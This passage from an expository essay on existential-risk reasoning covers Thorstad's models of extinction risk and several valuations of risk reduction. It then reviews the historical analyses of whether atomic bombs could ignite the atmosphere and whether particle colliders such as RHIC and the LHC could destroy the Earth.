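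The stakes in Balfour's story are also limited. If Pascal had thought the whole story a million times less likely, the pint would have been worth a hundred-thousandth of a life before he allowed for later extinction, and the mugger could not have raised the stakes by making the Earth habitable for longer. But the mugger could have switched to Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, which would outweigh almost any probability a person would think to name.

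### Why later dangers shrink the prize

Pascal was right to ask whether humanity would die out later, but he treated it as a single 99% chance. A billion years is ten million centuries, and humanity would have to survive every one. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calculates how low the risk of extinction must be for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long. It can be no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (his text has 1.6). Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, around 100,000 times higher.

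The philosopher had already worked out what this means for the value of preventing extinction. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts with a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose that the risk of extinction is the same in every century, *r*, and that each century humanity survives has the same value, *v*. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is:

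*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + …

Multiplying the series by 1 − *r* gives the same series without its first term. Therefore *V* − (1 − *r*)*V* = *v*(1 − *r*), which simplifies to:

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth the century itself plus everything that may follow, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore:

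(*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*

The risk *r* has cancelled out. The next table shows why, for people who halve this century's risk.

| Risk per century | Rise in the chance of surviving this century | Value of surviving it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 percentage points | 5*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 2% | 1 percentage point | 50*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.1 percentage points | 500*v* | 0.5*v* |

When the risk is high, halving it prevents more catastrophes, but the future it saves is shorter because later centuries are just as dangerous. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of humanity's existence, which is still a great deal but far less than 10⁵² lives.

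Comparing cuts of the same number of percentage points may seem fairer, since cutting the risk from 20% to 10% is probably harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%. A one-point cut is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%, so by this measure, people who think the danger is greater should value the cut less.

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, saving Balfour's world of a billion people from the plague adds an expected five centuries, or about 5 billion lives of a hundred years each. Balfour's pint is then worth five-millionths of a life, or a few hours of life. Thorstad uses GiveWell's figures to estimate that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so Pascal could save more than a week of life by giving them his £2.

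He finds a similar effect in a published estimate for biosecurity. In one model, a $250 billion programme to cut biological risk by 1% costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When he adds a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000.

The result depends on every century having the same value. If the *n*th century is worth *n* times as much as the present one, Thorstad shows that a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 20%. If value grows with the square of *n*, the cut is worth 4.5*v*. If each century were instead worth 25% more than the one before, growth would exactly offset a 20% risk, and the expected value of the future would have no upper limit. No civilisation could grow at that rate for ever, but even a long period of such growth would make the future far more valuable than it is in the simple model.

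### If the danger is temporary

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" once it has the technology to destroy itself, and becomes much safer if it learns to control that technology. If he is right, surviving the next few centuries would secure a very long future.

Thorstad adds this to the model. The risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then falls to a lower level for good. Let *S* be the expected value of the future once the danger has passed. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* then gains a small amount from the dangerous period, never more than *f* × *v*, plus:

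*f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *S*

The table gives his results for a 10% cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

The reply therefore requires the dangerous period to be short and the later risk to stay very low. For humanity to last ten million centuries on average, the later risk would have to be about one in ten million per century. Humanity would also have to reduce the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, which Ord puts at about one in 10,000 over the next century.

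Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall and finds none of them convincing.

- Humanity may become wiser. Ord hopes that it will grow more patient and more united, but Thorstad finds little detail on how that would reduce the risk by a factor of thousands. China and India each contain over 15% of the world's population, so a government that united every country would have fewer than seven times as many people to protect as either of them has now.
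- Richer societies may spend more on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner has a growth model in which they do, because extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer. Thorstad thinks this is the best of the three arguments, but consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas most people who fear extinction this century blame new technology. Each country would also prefer to leave the expense to others.
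- People may settle other planets. This would protect them against an asteroid, but Ord estimates the total risk this century at one in six, and nearly all of it comes from human activity.

He leaves aside a fourth possibility, that advanced AI might manage the other dangers.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* raises another objection to assuming constant risk, which implies that extinction is certain eventually. If humanity has many parts that survive or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail should drop very quickly as their number grows. As with the two safety valves, this depends on the failures being independent. A war on one planet might not affect the others, but a hostile AI or an engineered disease might reach them all.

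Longtermists do not have to be confident that the danger is temporary. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in ten million per century. In that future, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 160,000 centuries, so the 1-in-1,000 chance of it adds about 160 centuries to the cut's expected value. But this argument has the same structure as Bostrom's calculation, in which a small probability of an enormous future outweighs everything else. How far to trust the result depends on whether there is a reason for the 1-in-1,000 estimate.

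### Acting on one-in-a-million chances

Even if the stakes are as large as longtermists think, people may feel they should ignore very small chances of affecting them. Gregory Lewis, who works on reducing existential risk, points out that people routinely act on chances of about one in a million and think it sensible to do so.

A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights. Airlines still train pilots for engine failure, and pilots plan for one before every take-off. Many people vote in large elections even though the chance that one vote decides the result may be below one in a million. Lewis concludes that a risk of this size doesn't justify invoking Pascal's mugging. But he thinks one in 10 billion could reasonably count as Pascalian, and Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰ is far smaller.

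Critics reply that a pilot's briefing takes minutes and voting takes about an hour, whereas some people give their whole career to reducing extinction risk. If one career has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, the person will almost certainly fail to achieve their goal. Pascal also asked for a large part of a person's life, and some people would find that demand Pascalian even if the chance of success were 1%.

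An aviation engineer may spend a career preventing very unlikely accidents, but there are millions of flights a year, so a small improvement in safety will probably save somebody eventually. Extinction can happen only once. If a thousand people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of preventing it, there is about a 99.9% chance that none of them does. This won't bother someone who maximises expected value, but someone who wants to be fairly sure of having helped somebody may prefer other work, or may give extinction risk only part of their time. The section on advanced AI covers how much one person can change the risk from AI.

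### Counting only people alive today

The case for reducing extinction risk can be made without counting future generations. Many people think it is good to make existing people happy but that creating additional happy people has little or no value. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. It excludes the 10⁵² possible future lives from the calculation and leaves the roughly 8 billion people alive today.

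Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing extinction risk, counting only people alive at the time. The world's 7.6 billion people had an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so extinction would have taken about 247 billion years of life from them. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or one in 10,000 per year, and supposed that $1 billion could cut one year's risk by a hundredth, or one in a million. This would save 247,000 years of life in expectation, at about $4,000 per year of life. When he let the inputs vary, the cost ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, with an average of $9,200.

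Lewis considers this good value compared with extra healthcare spending in rich countries, though worse than the best global health programmes. To match a benchmark of $100 per year of life, the $1 billion would have to cut the risk by about 4 in 100,000, which is 40% of the annual risk he assumed. He took his estimate of what the money could achieve from earlier work on biosecurity, and he notes that the result depends heavily on this estimate.

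Governments often pay far more than $100 to save one year of a citizen's life. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies use for road safety and pollution to a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The measures would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and Shulman and Thornley assume they would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

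Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the measures would save, in expectation, about 181,500 of the 330 million Americans. At the US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life, about $7 million, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone exceeds the cost.

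The figure of 0.1 percentage points is the weak point, because it is the authors' judgement. They think 0.5 is more realistic, but if the true figure is 0.05, the measures cost more than they are worth to Americans. People can argue about this number using evidence on vaccines, laboratory safety or arms control, which nobody could do with a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that the longtermist argument "overshoots". If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, governments should build underground colonies and cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. Counting only present people limits what a government should spend, but the limit can still be high. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on the risk from AI is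 justified in most scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing.

The same view can also favour taking a risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. If people can expect to live another 40 years without it and another 400 if it goes well, developing it would increase their expected years of life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 90%. Bostrom finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting on this view, although in the online discussion of the paper he says that he would not endorse the view all things considered. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk, because a delay of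 a few decades would do those generations little harm, while extinction would prevent them from existing.

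## The atomic bomb and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, the physicists designing the first atomic bomb wondered whether the explosion might set fire to the air and kill everyone. They could analyse this danger with equations, whereas most of the probabilities in the last section were assumptions or personal judgements. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thinks this was the first time anyone seriously examined such a catastrophe.

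### How the worry arose

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Light nuclei can also release energy by fusing, as they do in the Sun. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they rarely fuse unless they are extremely hot and therefore moving very fast.

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss, among other things, whether the heat of a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether it could also ignite the nitrogen in the air. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, described what followed in an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future head, was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe checked the idea, found it "incredibly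 unlikely", and soon convinced the others. At Los Alamos, Teller asked the physicist Emil Konopinski to do a more thorough calculation.

Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first atomic explosion, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe said the thought never occurred to him during the test. He worried that a component he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

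In *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Wiescher and Langanke (2024) argue that the scientists could not have called igniting the atmosphere impossible at the time, because nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Bethe insisted that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test. Wiescher and Langanke disagree with him about how much theory can establish without measurements.

### Does the burning air gain energy faster than it loses it?

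Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified report in August 1946, a year after Trinity. Fusion can spread through the air only if the gas gains energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fragments fly off and heat the surrounding gas. The gas loses energy because nuclei pass some of it to electrons, which give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. The X-rays escape because air is transparent to them.

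The three physicists had no measurements of the reaction, so they chose to exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure. In their most pessimistic case, any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react, however slowly they were moving. Each reaction would release 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts), and all of that energy would stay where it was released.

Physicists also measure temperature in MeV, and 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees. At that temperature, nitrogen nuclei move relative to each other at about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second. Air contains about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, and each presents a target of 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. The energy gained per nucleus each second is therefore:

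½ × (4 × 10¹⁹) × (2 × 10⁻²⁴) × (1.9 × 10⁹) × 17.7 ≈ 1.3 million MeV

The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

The losses were larger than the gains at every temperature the authors considered. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It shrinks as the air gets hotter, falling to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, which they found disquieting.

The margin of 1.6 is less thin than it seems, because it applies to conditions far beyond the reach of any bomb. To sustain the reaction, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to 10 MeV. That would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb of the time heated the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, roughly 100,000 times cooler than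 10 MeV.

Even if a bomb were big enough, X-rays leaving the very large ball of hot air would collide with electrons and carry off some of the electrons' energy. This process, called Compton scattering after the same Arthur Compton, would cool the gas even faster. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it would make a chain reaction in air impossible.

They ended less confidently, writing that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread and that unlimited spread was even less likely, but that they could not rule out the air burning in some more complicated way than they had modelled. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They thought further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental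 basis.

### Compton's three in a million

The public heard a different account in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. It was slightly lower, so the work continued. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage.

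Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced this number. The 1946 report contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe and no result from which to derive one. Buck may have misreported Compton, but as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected the story, even though it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. Kent infers that Compton probably did say it.

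In 2000 Kent put the question to Bethe through another physicist, Kurt Gottfried. Bethe replied that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". He considered the report definitive and thought it gave no basis for a statement about probabilities, because the conditions for ignition could not plausibly be reached. In the 1970s he had blamed Buck instead, saying she had completely misunderstood Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

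In his remark, Compton also judged how much risk is acceptable, and that judgement can be considered apart from the estimate. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all is an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. That is small compared with the war's death toll, though it leaves out future generations. Yet Buck also quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending mankind. Taken literally, that would rule out even a one-in-a-billion chance, so the two remarks are hard to reconcile.

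### Excluded by physics, or merely improbable

In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the fear in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and cited Compton's figure. Bethe answered, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

The figures for asteroid 2024 YR4 were probabilities because only some of its possible orbits hit Earth. In the ignition calculation, if energy losses exceed gains under the most dangerous assumptions, they also exceed them under every milder one, and the fire always goes out. For someone who accepts the physics and the assumptions, no cases remain in which the atmosphere ignites.

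They can still doubt the calculation, because it might omit a reaction or contain an arithmetic error. Ord and colleagues' warning that an argument may be unsound also applies to claims of impossibility. A probability of ignition would then measure distrust of the reasoning, and the section on particle colliders gives a formula for it. But Compton could not have defended a figure of three in a million this way, because he had no record of how often arguments like this one fail.

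Bethe's wording grew firmer over the years. Time magazine reported that he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea "seems extremely unlikely". In 1946 he wrote that existing bombs were safe by enormous margins, but that scientists must examine each improved design in detail before testing it. By the 1970s, by which time the evidence had improved, he was calling ignition "impossible".

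### How physicists reduced the doubt

Doubt about a calculation shrinks when people replace its assumptions with measurements or reach the same answer by another route.

In 1946, Bethe made another argument by comparing bombs with stars. The centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees, hotter than any bomb of the time made the surrounding air or water, yet nuclear reactions there take millions of years. Stars can sustain them because heat takes so long to escape from such a large body. Bethe calculated that in water heated to the same temperature by a bomb, the most probable reactions would release energy at least 10²⁶ times too slowly to replace what radiation carried away. If common nuclei reacted much more readily than theory predicted, stars would already have used them up. He treated the comparison only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' figures for the temperature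 inside a star also come from theory.

The missing measurements came in the 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to find out how often nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen fuse. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the data. Wiescher and Langanke write that nitrogen fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

Dudley's article prompted a new calculation at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. Its director reported the results in a letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). The team again chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They treated fast-moving nitrogen nuclei as targets five times their geometric size and assumed a bomb that released the energy of 375 million tons of TNT in a fraction of a microsecond. In the calculation, the air stopped burning after adding less than 2.5%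 to the bomb's energy. For the sea, the team assumed more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, and the reaction added 0.006%. Batzel called ignition "completely impossible".

By then, physicists had also spent years trying to start fusion on purpose. In 1942 they had thought that an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium. Bethe recalled that igniting it proved very difficult, even though deuterium is a far better fusion fuel than air.

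None of this was available in July 1945. The people who went ahead with Trinity relied on theory and deliberately pessimistic assumptions. How reassuring that should have been depends partly on how reliable such calculations are, and a later test from the same laboratory gives some reason for concern.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific with a force of 15 megatons, or 15 million tons of TNT. Scientists had predicted 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, though other accounts give slightly different figures. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

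The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. According to the usual explanation, they overlooked that fast neutrons also produce tritium from lithium-7, so the bomb had much more usable fuel than they thought.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), both at Los Alamos, reject this explanation in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They agree that the laboratory's scientists knew little about lithium-7 at the time, since the best figure for its tritium production rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when they simulated the test with modern codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with Livermore's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error elsewhere, perhaps in the equations describing how materials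 behave under extreme heat and pressure, and they say the true cause may never be fully understood.

Whatever the cause, the error shows that leading experts in the field could misjudge a thermonuclear explosion by more than a factor of two. If the safety factor of 1.6 had applied at temperatures that bombs actually reach, an error that large in the rate of energy gain could have eliminated it.

But the two calculations had different purposes. Bravo's designers wanted the most accurate prediction they could make, which could be too high or too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted to know whether ignition was possible even on assumptions that favoured it, and many of their errors would therefore have overstated the danger. Doubling a bomb's power would also have left it far short of what ignition requires. The bomb in Livermore's simulation was 25 times as powerful as Bravo, and the reaction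 in the air still died out.

A single failure also can't show how often such calculations go wrong. People remember Bravo because the prediction failed so badly, and a fair count would have to include the tests that went as expected. The kind of mistake the designers made matters too. Overlooking a reaction could have undermined the ignition report as well. An error about how a bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure is less worrying, because the 1946 argument concerned ordinary air and hardly depended on that behavior.

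## Particle colliders and the destruction of the Earth

The physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the air had little to rely on except theory. Half a century later, physicists faced a similar fear about particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. They could also cite evidence from nature, where such collisions have occurred for billions of years. They have argued since about how strongly that record suggests colliders are safe.

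The fear that a collider could destroy the Earth became public in 1999, shortly before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. A reader had written to *Scientific American* about black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that the black hole scenario was not credible, but that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of producing something called a strangelet, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article. He did not find a disaster plausible, but the press took up the story, and the laboratory's director asked Wilczek and three colleagues for a safety report. The fear returned in 2008, when CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

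### Three feared disasters

Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains strange quarks. Nobody has found one, but theorists cannot rule out that such matter is more stable than ordinary nuclei. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how a negatively charged strangelet might consume the Earth. It would attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it and become positive, then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract another. Once it reached about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would sink to the Earth's centre. The planet might end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positive strangelet would be harmless, because it would gather a cloud of electrons and sit in matter like an ordinary atom.

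In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the Brookhaven committee (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues) lists four conditions for this disaster: strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) must last long enough to do harm, the strangelets must have a negative charge, and a collision must be able to make them. The committee thought each condition unlikely. For the last, the difficulty is that strangelets are cold and dense, while the collisions are hot.

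Vacuum decay is possible if empty space is not in its lowest-energy state. A violent enough collision might then create a bubble of the lower state, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The third fear is that a collider could make a black hole. In conventional theory, gravity between particles is far too weak for this. In some theories, however, space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might then produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost immediately. The danger would come from one that did not evaporate, stayed inside the Earth and grew by absorbing matter.

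### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the atmosphere with far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have done so already.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), written for CERN, estimates that about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so it receives about 250,000 of these cosmic rays a second, and has received more than 3 × 10²² since it formed. CERN planned about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors. The Earth has therefore undergone roughly 100,000 times as many such collisions as were planned for the whole LHC programme, and the Sun about a billion times as many. *Comparison of cosmic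 ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) separately estimates 6 × 10²² collisions on Earth over four billion years, which is within a factor of about two of the first estimate.

The number of relevant past collisions is even larger for vacuum decay, because a bubble that formed almost anywhere in the visible universe could have reached us by now. Jaffe and colleagues updated a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees and found about 10⁴⁷ past collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so they put the chance that it triggers vacuum decay below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Counting only past collisions between gold nuclei raises the bound to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

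The comparison with cosmic rays is incomplete for strangelets and black holes, because a collider could produce slower ones. A cosmic ray usually hits a nucleus that is almost at rest, so the products keep moving at close to the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their momentum cancels, so the products may be nearly stationary. A fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit another nucleus, and a fast black hole without electric charge might pass straight through the Earth, but slow ones might stay inside it.

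### Bounds for RHIC

Jaffe and colleagues tried to bound the risk from strangelets with evidence from the Moon, which has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei there about 10²⁸ times in five billion years. They assumed that a strangelet from such a collision was a million times less likely to come to rest intact than one from RHIC. On that assumption, the Moon has survived the equivalent of 10²² RHIC collisions, so the chance of disaster per collision should be below about 10⁻²². Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on the total risk.

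That count includes collisions at much lower energies than RHIC's. If strangelets form only at RHIC's energy, or only in collisions involving gold, fewer of the Moon's collisions are relevant and the bound is weaker. If both restrictions apply, the calculation gives a bound of 1, which is no limit.

Dar and colleagues made the most pessimistic assumption about speed, that strangelets form only at rest relative to the collision. Any that formed on the Moon would then have been moving fast and would have broken up, so they looked instead at rare collisions in space between two cosmic rays travelling in opposite directions. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas clouds that form stars, and a star that contained one would eventually die in something like a supernova. Supernovae are too rare for this to happen often.

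The last column of the table multiplies each bound by a world population of six billion.

| Evidence | Assumption | Upper bound for ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron nuclei at lower energies can make strangelets | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon | Needs gold, but lower energies are enough | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon | Needs RHIC's energy, but iron is enough | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
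| Moon | Needs both gold and RHIC's energy | 1 | 6 billion |
| Supernovae | Strangelets destroy stars quickly | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Supernovae | Strangelets destroy stars very slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

The supernova argument fails if strangelets decay after, say, a second. Strangelets made in space would disappear long before they reached a star, but one made at RHIC would have time to stop in nearby matter and start growing. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that no purely empirical limit is fully satisfactory under worst-case assumptions, and they relied mainly on theory. The chance that RHIC would ever make a typical dangerous strangelet was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ according to one model designed to overestimate production.

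The supernova method also gets weaker at higher energies, because very energetic cosmic rays are rare. Dar and colleagues calculated that the safety margin for lead collisions at the LHC would be about 50,000 times smaller than for RHIC. This raises the bound from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻³. They did not think the danger was nearly that large, but they advised finding better arguments before the LHC ran.

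### How small is small enough?

The last column of the table expresses the bounds as expected deaths, as Kent did. Dar and colleagues had called their main bound "safe and stringent", but Kent pointed out that it allowed 120 expected deaths. The most conservative bound implied by the Brookhaven committee's figures, leaving aside the case with no limit, allowed 60,000. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent replied by asking whether anyone would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, and he was sure they would not. Standard risk analysis assumes that people are averse to risk, so it treats a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives.

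These bounds are upper limits on the risk, not forecasts. Kent accepts that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. He objected that physicists had presented the bounds as enough reassurance on their own. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year adds up to 1 over that period, so it is consistent with RHIC probably destroying the Earth in that time. The Brookhaven committee wrote in the first version of its report that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and removed the remark after Kent criticised it.

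In a 2015 note, Kent showed that the Moon's survival proves even less than the bounds suggest. The committee's figures correspond to a risk at which the Moon would have encountered one dangerous strangelet on average, which would still have left it a 37% chance of surviving. Excluding a risk with 95% confidence requires an average of three such encounters, so every bound based on the Moon's survival becomes three times weaker.

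Kent derived an acceptable risk from existing policy. Britain's radiation protection board required operators of nuclear waste sites to keep the risk of certain events below one in a million per year, where each event would typically kill about five people. The world's population was about a billion times that number, so to be consistent, the risk of killing everyone should be a billion times smaller, or about 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

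He then included future generations. If ten billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for 100 years, there will be 10¹⁷ of them. That is ten million times the number alive at once, so the acceptable risk falls to 10⁻²² per year. Kent called these assumptions optimistic, and Thorstad's model from the section on extinction shows how much the result depends on them. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century from other causes, it can expect to last only about five centuries, even if it survives the current one. The acceptable risk would then be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ per year.

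Kent considered several objections:

- The argument ignores benefits. He partly agreed, since an experiment might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that may be larger than 10⁻¹⁵. But in that case physicists should argue that the benefits justify the risk. They had claimed that the risk was negligible.
- Such strict limits would stop all progress. Kent doubted this, because nobody had tried to meet them. More theoretical work, and a cautious start to the experiment, could probably have improved RHIC's bounds a great deal.
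- People care about more than survival and often take risks for pleasure. He replied that saving lives is the value on which the public agrees most widely, which is why policy already uses it.
- A risk smaller than that of a giant asteroid impact, about one in a billion per year, should be acceptable. Kent answered that an unavoidable danger does not entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one on other people. A factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that many more die of natural causes.

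Kent's argument shows that the upper bounds on the risk were not enough by themselves to justify running RHIC, so the case for running it depended on trusting theory. The argument does not show that Brookhaven should have cancelled the collider, because an upper bound cannot justify a precaution by itself.

### Why survivors see a clean record

The cosmic-ray argument has another weakness, which affects even the enormous numbers for vacuum decay. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived so far. If vacuum decay wiped out a typical region of space every 10,000 years, a few regions would still escape for billions of years by luck, and all the observers would live there and see a clean record. This bias, which arises because only survivors can examine the record, is called an observation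 selection effect. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) makes the same point about natural disasters. Even if we might expect a catastrophe in the future, we cannot expect to find traces of a past one that would have prevented us from existing.

We can avoid this bias by looking at things whose destruction would not have affected us. No other planet in the solar system has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. This evidence would still be biased if a collapsing planet would also have destroyed the Earth, for instance by throwing out strangelets.

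The remedy does not work for vacuum decay, because the bubble travels at the speed of light and gives no warning. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If equal numbers of habitable planets formed at 5 billion and 9 billion years, and vacuum decay destroyed any given region once every billion years on average, the region around a late planet would have to survive four billion years longer. The chance of that is e⁻⁴, or about 1 in 55, so almost all observers would live on early planets. Using a realistic model of planet formation, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen no more than about once per billion years.

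They then used the Brookhaven review's claim that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as colliders. Dividing one in a billion per year by 1,000 gives an upper bound of 10⁻¹² per year for the risk from colliders, which they called reassuringly small.

Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* explained an error in the first version of their paper. The Earth's formation date is informative only if the catastrophe can sterilise a region before the planet exists. Vacuum decay can do that, but a strangelet or an asteroid can only destroy a planet that has already formed. A planet that forms late needs no more luck to escape these than one that forms early, so the Earth's age is not evidence of how dangerous they are. In the revised version, Tegmark and Bostrom used the formation date only for vacuum decay and thanked Kent, among others, for spotting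 loopholes.

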